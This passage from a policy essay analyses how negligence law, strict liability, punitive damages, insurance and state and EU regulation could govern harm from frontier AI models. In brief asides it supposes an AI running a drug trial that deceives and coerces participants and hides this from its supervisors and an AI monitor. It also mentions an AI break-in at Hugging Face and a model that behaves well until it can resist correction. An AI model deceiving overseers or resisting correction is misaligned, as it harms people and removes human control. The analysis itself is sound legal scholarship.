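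The hospitals sue. This example assumes that the longer test would have revealed the danger, that the company would then have delayed the release, and that the court does not let the company escape liability by blaming the criminals. Engineers from two rival companies testify that the ordinary exercises were acceptable, and the outside researchers testify that they were not.

| Legal test | What the court decides | Likely result |
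|---|---|---|
| Strict customary care | Whether developers usually run the longer test | The company wins |
| Bolam | Whether a responsible body of developers accepts the ordinary exercises | The company wins if the rivals' engineers count as such a body |
| Bolam with the Bolitho exception | Whether the engineers' opinion can be logically supported | The company probably wins, unless they cannot explain why they ignored the warning |
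| *The T.J. Hooper* | Whether reasonable care required the longer test | Either side could win |

Under the Bolam test, the hospitals' best argument is that the rivals' engineers are not a responsible body, because their employers would also be liable if the practice were found negligent. A judge might be sympathetic, but the court in *De Freitas* accepted a body of spinal surgeons who had built their careers on the operation they defended.

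Whether the *Bolitho* exception applies depends on the engineers' reasons. They might say that a short exercise lets developers compare results across models, and that few criminals could afford to run a model for as long as the researchers propose. That argument is coherent even if it is wrong, and would probably be enough. It would be less convincing if the company's own records showed that the model did far better with more time. The company would then have known of a grave danger that it could easily investigate, like the doctor in *Hucks* who withheld penicillin.

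Following *The T.J. Hooper*, the court could reject the industry's custom and side with the outside researchers, but it would still have to weigh the cost of the longer test against the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the test costs $10 million, including the delay. If it lowers the chance of a billion-dollar attack from 3% to 1%, as the researchers believe, it prevents $20 million of expected loss and the company was negligent. If it lowers the chance only to 2.5%, as the rivals' engineers believe, it prevents $5 million and the company was not negligent. The court would have to choose between these two estimates, which nobody has been able to check.

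A court that ruled for the hospitals would also be going further than Hand did, because some tugs already carried radios, while no developer in this case runs the longer test. The decision would be closer to *Helling*. The hospitals' position would be stronger than Barbara Helling's in one respect, because outside experts had said before the injury that the practice was inadequate. It would be stronger still if even one rival adopted the longer test, because the court could then point to a developer that had managed it.

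### How developers are writing their practice down

Much of the uncertainty in this case comes from not knowing what developers normally do, but their safety frameworks are beginning to provide a record. In a typical framework, the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes how it tests for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published early versions in 2023 and 2024. The companies choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards themselves and can change them.

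OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. It also adds a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case could help a court because it records the company's reasoning before anyone is hurt, so a judge would not have to rely on explanations that experts construct afterwards. But the company still decides how much evidence is enough.

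Legislators first tried to impose a standard from outside the industry. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It listed several considerations, including whether a company's safety protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers, but made none of them conclusive, much as Hand treated custom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose another approach, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. The veto left ordinary negligence law in place, and Choi's essay, written days earlier, had pointed out that courts could allow negligence claims against developers without a new law.

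SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of using a model internally. The law does not set the danger thresholds. It requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices",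 but does not identify those practices.

Supporters of this approach argue that developers have most of the expertise and that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for that reason. SB 53's own computing threshold shows the problem with fixed rules, because it would miss a dangerous model if a developer learned to train it with less computing power. The law therefore requires a state agency to recommend updates every year.

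The drawback is that a company can be punished for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. Suppose one developer commits to a month of outside testing and stops after three weeks, while another commits only to "appropriate" testing and does one week. The first has broken the law even though it took more care than the second, which may have complied. Fines are also capped at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), which is small for companies of this size.

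New York's RAISE Act has moved toward the same model. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that courts could have applied to the whole industry. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's financial regulator can write further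 rules, so New York may eventually specify some of what California leaves to companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has enacted a similar law. The future of all three laws is uncertain because an executive order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

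The European Union gives a regulator a larger role. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means. Signatories must evaluate their models for listed dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents within fixed periods. They must also keep a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. Each developer proposes how much risk is acceptable but has to justify its proposal to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers from August 2026.

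| Document | Status in December 2026 | Fixed rules | Standards | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Voluntary unless a law requires one | Whatever the company adopts | Whatever the company adopts | Nearly everything |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Some procedures | Reasonable care | How to meet the standard |
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Few | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
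| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Describe practices "in detail" | Thresholds, tests and safeguards, subject to later regulations |
| EU code | Voluntary, backed by binding duties | Listed dangers, reporting deadlines | "State-of-the-art" framework | Acceptable risk, subject to the regulator's review |

None of these documents sets the standard of care that an American court would apply when someone sues. The RAISE Act does not give injured people a right to sue over violations, but it preserves whatever rights they have under other laws. A hospital's lawyer could still use a company's framework the way lawyers use a clinical guideline, to show that the company skipped a step it considered necessary. The California and New York legislatures have also declared in their statutes that publishing a framework is already an "industry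 best practice". That would help a lawyer argue that a developer without a framework was careless, but would help much less in arguing that a published framework was too weak.

The new laws will also produce incident reports, and developers might learn from them as anesthesiologists learned from closed claims. California's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in 2027. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, although California has since sued the company over it.

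## Why irreversible harm weakens judgment after the fact

California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because the damage was limited. The courts were open, the company had money, and other developers could study what had gone wrong before anything worse happened. Malpractice law assumes these conditions, but a large enough AI accident could remove them. Economists have long compared judging harm afterwards with preventing it beforehand, and their arguments support different conclusions.

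### The cost of rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards partly by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what they should require. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict what a court will expect of them, and the court must then decide what the standard required in each case.

Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $2 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a vague standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 each time (all invented numbers). The standard is cheaper overall if people apply it 36 times or fewer. Otherwise, the rule is cheaper. Rules, such as a speed limit on a busy road, therefore suit frequent, similar events, while standards suit rare, varied ones. This fits Learned Hand's failure to find a general rule about absent bargees.

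An AI catastrophe would be rare and might never happen, so if frequency were all that mattered, a standard would suit it better than a rule. Legislators could spend years writing rules for a disaster that never happens, and they might well prepare for the wrong one.

But cost depends on how often people have to apply the law, which is far more often than disasters happen. Developers regularly apply it when they decide how to test and contain their models, even if no catastrophe follows. A speed limit likewise applies to all drivers, though most who speed don't crash.

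Frequency also doesn't account for the size of the harm. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires. If a clear rule lowered the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one in a million, it would prevent $10 million of expected loss, five times the cost of writing the rule.

Even if a standard is the better choice, inspectors can apply it before an accident happens. They could find a company's tests inadequate after the company has run them but before it releases the model.

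### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors for deciding when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers know the most about their own models, which favors liability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil says the key advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe, because the company has to work that out or pay for the consequences. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms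 from safe ones has to set the same requirement for all of them, so the safe firms spend too much on precautions and the dangerous firms too little.

However, a developer can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. Weil himself says that even the leading companies don't really know how to build safe systems. A company that underestimates a danger will take too little care, even if it could pay for all the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of an AI insurance company, lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the AI industry's problems. If five companies estimate the danger of the same project and only one goes ahead, it is probably the one with the lowest estimate, which may well be too low. A regulator may also know things that developers don't, such as which criminals are trying to steal a model.

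Liability deters less when a defendant cannot pay for the harm, which favors regulation. A defendant who cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. They have no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant when it should not, because an accident could cause billions of dollars in losses that the utility could not cover. It might then spend too little on running the plant safely. An AI developer could make the same two mistakes by training a model that is too dangerous to build and testing it too little.

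The chance of a lawsuit is harder to judge. Shavell (1983) notes that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. AI harm can be hard to trace when several companies contributed to a product. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the firm is fairly clearly responsible, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also responsible. A spectacular accident would be easier to trace, since few companies could have built the model that caused it.

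In theory, liability costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that lawsuits cost money only when harm occurs, while a regulator usually has to check people who never harm anyone. But several estimates he cites put the cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches victims. Supervising frontier developers would also cost little compared with the possible harm, because there are so few of them.

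Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should mainly control typical accidents, while regulation should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot's bad medical advice is much like an ordinary accident, but helping someone make a biological weapon is much closer to the hazards he would regulate.

### A precaution that only society would buy

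The importance of ability to pay is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. Shavell's 1983 model gives the firm's expected liability:

Expected liability = P × Q × (the smaller of L and A)

P is the probability of the accident, L is the loss, Q is the chance that a lawsuit follows, and A is the firm's assets. If a successful lawsuit is certain, Q is 1. The firm can lose at most its $100 billion in assets, so its expected liability is $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

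Now suppose that a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk, sparing society $10 billion in expected losses. The firm would spend $1 billion to save only $100 million, so if it cared only about money, it would skip the precaution. After the accident, a court using the Hand formula would easily find the firm negligent, because the burden was a tenth of the expected loss, but the victims would receive at most one cent per dollar lost.

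Once the loss exceeds the firm's assets, a larger loss gives the firm no more reason to take care. If the accident would do $100 trillion of harm instead of $10 trillion, the precaution is worth ten times as much to society, but the firm's expected liability is still $100 million.

A firm would need to be worth more than $1 trillion before the threat of liability made this precaution worth buying. Google's parent company is worth more than that, so some developers are less judgment-proof than others. But a company's market value consists largely of expected future profits, and many of those would vanish if its model caused a disaster. The victims would probably recover much less than the company was worth beforehand.

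Shavell found in 1986 that limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to take care less under negligence law than under strict liability. Suppose the only available precaution costs $60 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it lowers the firm's expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, so the firm would not buy it. Under negligence law, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it would spend $60 million to avoid $100 million in expected liability. This advantage shrinks if the firm expects a jury influenced by hindsight to find it negligent anyway. Even under negligence law, the firm wouldn't buy the $1 billion precaution, which costs more than its whole expected liability.

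The example shows only that the threat of damages would add very little to developers' other motives, not that they would ignore a danger to the whole world. Doctors take more care than the threat of damages can explain, and AI developers have consciences and reputations too. They could also die in the disaster. Weil accepts this, but points out that their own deaths would be a far smaller loss than the deaths of eight billion people, so fear of dying would not make them take the full harm into account.

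In Shavell's 1983 model, it is usually best to combine regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it, so the minimum can be lower than it could without liability. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm they cause, the threat of lawsuits may not lead any of them to exceed the minimum. For precautions against a catastrophe, a regulator should therefore probably set the minimum as if lawsuits did not exist.

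### Four different failures

Judgment after the fact might fail for reasons other than lack of money. People often describe the harms they fear most from AI as irreversible, but that word is vague. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. It is more useful to separate four problems that can occur independently.

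Whether damages exceed the developer's assets depends on the size of the harm, not on whether it is permanent. If an AI system destroyed $10 trillion of property, people could eventually replace all of it, but the developer could not pay for the work. A richer defendant or a large enough insurance fund would solve this problem.

**Nobody is left to sue or judge.** Human extinction is the extreme case, but a disaster that stopped the courts would have the same legal effect. Q in Shavell's formula would fall to zero, so even the richest company would have no expected liability.

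**Money cannot repair the loss.** Malpractice law already faces this problem whenever a patient dies. The court's award to the family cannot fully compensate for the death, but it may still make doctors more careful. The award may also be too small to deter enough. According to the AXRP interview, American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, while courts tend to award less, largely because they leave out what the person's life was worth to that person. Even a company that could pay every such award would therefore have too little reason to prevent deaths.

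Courts and professions improve their standards by learning from many cases. Anesthesiologists needed hundreds of claims to find the common causes of their accidents, and Massachusetts took 88 years to abandon the locality rule. If the first case ends civilization, nobody can use it to write a better standard.

| Event | Damages exceed assets | Nobody left to sue or judge | Money cannot repair it | No second case |
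|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after bad AI advice | No | No | Yes | No |
| A cyberattack destroys $10 trillion of property | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineered disease kills a million people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Humanity dies out or permanently loses control to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary law routinely handles the harms in the first row. Those in the next two rows would probably bankrupt the developer and leave most victims uncompensated, but a government could still pay some of them and change the law. Tran warns that such harms could exceed what any one country can remedy. Judging after the fact becomes impossible only in the last row.

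### The value of waiting

If some mistakes cannot be corrected, there may be a reason to delay a decision even when acting now looks worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the classic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. A society can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. Preservation therefore has extra value because it leaves people free to use what they learn, even if the decision maker does not dislike risk.

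Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can never recall them all, because other people can copy them. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $20 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model will do $100 billion of harm if nobody can withdraw it, or $5 billion if the developer can switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefits of a safe model to $18 billion. The table gives the average result of each choice.

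| Choice | Model cannot be withdrawn | Model can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $8 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Wait, and the tests show whether it is dangerous | $16.2 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Wait, but the tests show nothing, and release anyway | $6.2 billion | $15.7 billion |

When the developer can withdraw the model, releasing it now is best, and everyone learns from experience. Malpractice law similarly lets doctors act and corrects them later, which is sensible when one mistake does limited damage. But waiting for good tests is worth about twice as much as releasing the model now if nobody can withdraw it.

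The Hand formula can also count this benefit if a court treats delay as a precaution. In the example, waiting for good tests costs $1.8 billion on average and prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so a developer that did not wait would be negligent. But a court would work this out only after the developer could no longer choose to wait.

OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as in the last row of the table. This seriously limits the value of delaying an AI model's release, because some dangers may appear only when millions of people use the model. A rival might also publish a similar model during the delay, in which case the tests would protect nobody. Delay can also cause permanent harm. If the model could have helped find a treatment a year earlier, some patients will die who would have lived.

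### The case for judging afterwards anyway

Liability can still be useful for most harm from AI, which is far less dramatic than the worked example. For example, a radiologist might ignore a correct warning, or a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. In cases like these, the company can usually pay, the courts still function, and there will be many more cases to learn from.

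In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages as a partial remedy but holds that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Suppose that AI causes 10,000 ordinary injuries a year, costing $100,000 each, for a total of $1 billion. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds $10 billion of expected harm, although in most years no disaster happens. If the chance is one in 100,000, the disaster adds only $100 million, and ordinary injuries account for ten times as much expected harm. Nobody can measure this probability well. But the disagreement is mainly about how much advance control to add, since lawsuits can deal with the ordinary injuries either way.

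A stronger objection is that advance rules can also be wrong. Tran argues that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. A rule written for last year's models may require expensive tests for a danger that has passed and miss a new one. The harm from advance rules may also go unnoticed, because a patient who dies while a good diagnostic system waits for approval may never have heard of it, whereas a patient injured by a bad system may sue.

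But courts make mistakes too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing useful things. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this uncertainty because companies then know what level of safety is enough. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would protect companies that meet the standards from liability altogether in some situations, and only reduce the penalties in others.

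Weil would not let safety rules replace liability, because he doubts that governments know which precautions work. His position seems better for ordinary injuries, where the threat of damages gives developers a reason to do more than the rules require. For the largest disasters, developers could not pay the damages, so they already have little to fear from liability. Protecting them from it would therefore remove little deterrence, but it would also bring little benefit.

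Regulators may also know less than courts eventually learn. A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, hear experts from both sides, and examine the accident. Shavell lists the use of victims' knowledge as an advantage of liability. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release has no accident to examine, but the law could let it demand the same records and question the same experts beforehand. The court would still know which danger turned out to be real, but that knowledge also causes hindsight bias.

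The most hopeful argument is that small accidents will come before large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face gave courts, legislators and developers a chance to respond while the damage was still limited. If one serious accident in 100 becomes a catastrophe, there will be 99 smaller ones first, on average. If one in three does, there will be only two on average, and a third of the time the first serious accident will be the catastrophe.

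Small accidents can teach courts and developers how to prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. Models that cheat whenever they can will leave plenty of evidence to learn from, but a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction may leave none before then.

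## How liability could act before a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make AI developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. A court could do this when the conduct that risks such a disaster first causes an injury small enough for the developer to pay for.

### Paying for a disaster that has not happened

Weil's plan combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He prefers strict liability because negligence law requires too little of a developer when nobody knows how to make a model safe. To prove negligence, the injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts don't usually count "not building it" as one. A developer that took every known precaution would therefore owe nothing. Under strict liability it would still have to pay, so it would have a reason to invent new precautions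 or wait until someone else does.

American courts can apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care, as they did with early aviation. Using AI is now too common to qualify, but training a frontier model is still uncommon enough that it could.

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond compensation. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000.

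Compensation for the 100 participants comes to $10 million, or $100,000 each. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done far worse, and the people who released it probably could not have known that the harm would be so limited. Suppose the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

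That award covers the full risk only if every system this dangerous causes a smaller accident first. If only one in five does, the developers of the other four pay nothing, and each award has to be five times as large:

Punitive damages per accident = expected uncompensable harm ÷ chance of a compensable accident

The firm in the earlier example is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. The table shows the damages the firm would have to pay for each compensable accident to cover this expected harm, not counting compensation for the accident itself.

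| Chance of a compensable accident | Punitive damages needed | Most the firm can pay | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Once the chance of a smaller accident falls below 10%, the award exceeds the firm's worth and the judgment-proof problem returns. Punitive damages could still give the firm reason to buy the $1 billion precaution that would remove the risk of catastrophe. Without them, its expected liability for the catastrophe was only $100 million. Even at a 5% chance of a smaller accident, punitive damages raise the amount it expects to pay to $5 billion, so buying the precaution saves it money.

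### Constitutional limits

American law does not currently allow awards like these. Punitive damages normally require proof of malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that victims of AI could seldom prove either. Many states also cap punitive damages. Florida, for example, usually limits them to three times the compensatory damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a punitive award of $2 million to a man whose new car had lost $4,000 in value because BMW had secretly repainted it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the accident in the worked example did $100 million of harm, the $50 billion award would be 500 times the compensation, the same ratio as in the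 BMW case. At nine times, the award would be $900 million. With a 20% chance of an accident, the firm would expect to pay $180 million, so it would skip the precaution.

Weil notes that some precedents do support high multiples. The most helpful is probably *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had succeeded. Weil reasons similarly about near misses. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the harm in an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the lawsuit.

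Weil answers that his awards serve the basic purpose of punitive damages, because compensation alone would deter too little. He also argues that state courts could drop the malice requirement. Legislatures certainly could. But neither can overrule the Supreme Court on due process, so a legislature might do better to charge developers a fee or fine based on the risk. That would also avoid giving 100 people $2 billion for the danger to everyone else.

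### Estimating the risk and hiding the warning signs

A jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil calls this a formidable challenge and has urged AI safety researchers to work on it. His main reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a precaution was worth taking. The jury, unlike a regulator, would also have an accident to examine.

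The jury, however, needs a more precise estimate than the regulator does. In the worked example, a regulator deciding whether to require the $1 billion precaution needs to know only that the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%, so it doesn't matter whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%. For the jury, that difference changes the award from $50 billion to $500 billion. The jurors would also have just heard about a real accident, which the flood experiment suggests would raise their estimate.

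A more serious problem is that a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose the firm could spend $100 million on a filter that catches embarrassing failures, lowering the chance of a compensable accident from 20% to 1% but leaving the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. If juries kept awarding $50 billion, the firm would expect to pay $500 million in damages, or $600 million including the filter. That is less than the $1 billion precaution that would remove the danger. If juries noticed the filter and raised the award to $1 trillion, the firm could pay only a tenth of it, so its expected total would be $1.1 billion, barely more than the cost of the precaution.

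Weil would have courts base the award partly on how closely the two dangers are connected. Punitive damages would be high if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, and low or zero if not. That removes the reward for buying the filter, but it also means nobody charges the firm for the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if warning accidents are rare, or if the precautions that prevent them do little about larger disasters. He sees no strong reason to expect either. Both would be true, though, of a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

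### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in *Lawfare* that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted that tort law could handle very large harms and thought judges would change it too slowly. They also thought overconfident developers might ignore the threat of liability, and strict liability could hinder innovation.

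Weil wants tort law at the center because it directly addresses what he considers the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk without paying for it. The textbook remedy is a tax, which suits carbon emissions because a ton of carbon dioxide does roughly predictable damage, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks, it is hard to predict how much danger a given training run adds, but often possible to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

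He agrees that lawsuits may be too slow and asks legislatures to write strict liability and punitive damages into law before the first big case. Developers would then adjust to the damages they expected to pay, even before a court had awarded any. On innovation, he argues that strict liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful research directly instead of letting companies impose risks on the public. Strict liability is only this selective if developers capture most of the benefits of their models. If a medical model saves many lives and its developer earns only a small part of that value, full liability could stop a project whose benefits exceed its risks, unless the subsidy is well chosen.

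Weil's best argument is still that strict liability rewards companies for inventing new precautions. A regulator can require companies to adopt a practice that already works, but can't easily make them discover a better one. He says his opponents accept that only strict liability has this advantage.

He also concedes that liability has gaps. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability, and governments might take over the most powerful projects. Perhaps no company can keep a hostile state from stealing its models, so he would accept some direct regulation of security. Courts also cannot trace every kind of harm. For example, if Meta published a model and a rival learned from it, and this pushed OpenAI into releasing something dangerous too early, nobody could hold Meta liable for the resulting harm.

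Supporters of liability and supporters of regulation agree more than their argument over which should be central suggests. Weil's plan for the largest risks would need legislation. To deal with overconfident developers, he would forbid the release of a dangerous model without enough insurance or capital. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, and it is in effect a license, with an insurer instead of an official deciding who gets one.

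### When insurers make their customers safer

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover, or persuade investors to put up the money instead. Either way, the developer would start paying for the risk at release, and someone more cautious than its founders would have examined the decision.

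But an insurer can run out of money too. Suppose the law requires $50 billion of coverage. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost the insurer only $50 billion, so at a chance of 0.1% it would charge about $50 million for the risk, far too little to make anyone buy the $1 billion precaution. Compulsory insurance works much better when combined with punitive damages for near misses. If there is a 20% chance of a $50 billion award, the insurer has to charge about $10 billion, and it would give a large discount to a firm that bought the precaution. Some legislatures would first have to allow insurers to pay punitive damages, which states including California and New York prohibit.

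Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. An insurer can make customers bear part of each loss, charge safer customers less, inspect their work, require certain precautions or refuse coverage altogether. Some insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information that might be used against them in court.

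Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. A company whose product hurts its own customers loses sales, which gives it some reason to be careful. Outsiders can't apply that pressure, and people are especially bad at thinking about rare disasters. For frontier AI, he recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet his requirement. He thinks the scheme would work best if the law made liability strict and directed all claims at one party.

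A single mutual insurer would have no competitor to undercut it. Each developer would share the others' losses and so have a reason to care about their safety. But an insurer owned by five developers might be as reluctant as they are to demand expensive tests. Trout doubts that a suitable insurer would appear without government intervention.

### The nuclear precedent

The main precedent is nuclear power. In 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, and power companies didn't want to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the available insurance, promised government money above that amount, and capped the total. Since 1975, the industry has supplied most of this additional money. If damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own coverage, now $500 million, the operators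 of every reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any loss above that.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggest the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A company that doesn't have to pay for damage above a cap has less reason to worry about the worst outcomes, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. In the worked example, $16 billion would pay for 0.16% of the loss. Weil adds that regulators can simply require reactors to be safe because engineers know how to make them so, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

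The way nuclear utilities share losses may offer a better lesson than the cap on their liability. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American utilities feared that one more accident anywhere would end the industry, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers, many of them from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The utilities' mutual property insurer has used the institute's ratings in setting premiums. Peers set this standard of care, but they apply it before anyone is hurt, and they lose money if they are too lenient.

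AI developers might copy this arrangement, but most American utilities at the time had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew about safety. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard similar secrets. Federal inspectors also backed the nuclear institute and could shut a plant down.

### The European directive

The European Union has adopted a milder form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. Member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products sold after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

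An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This could help a patient injured by a diagnostic system whose workings nobody can explain.

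A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer loses this defense if researchers discover the defect while it still controls the product, for example through software updates.

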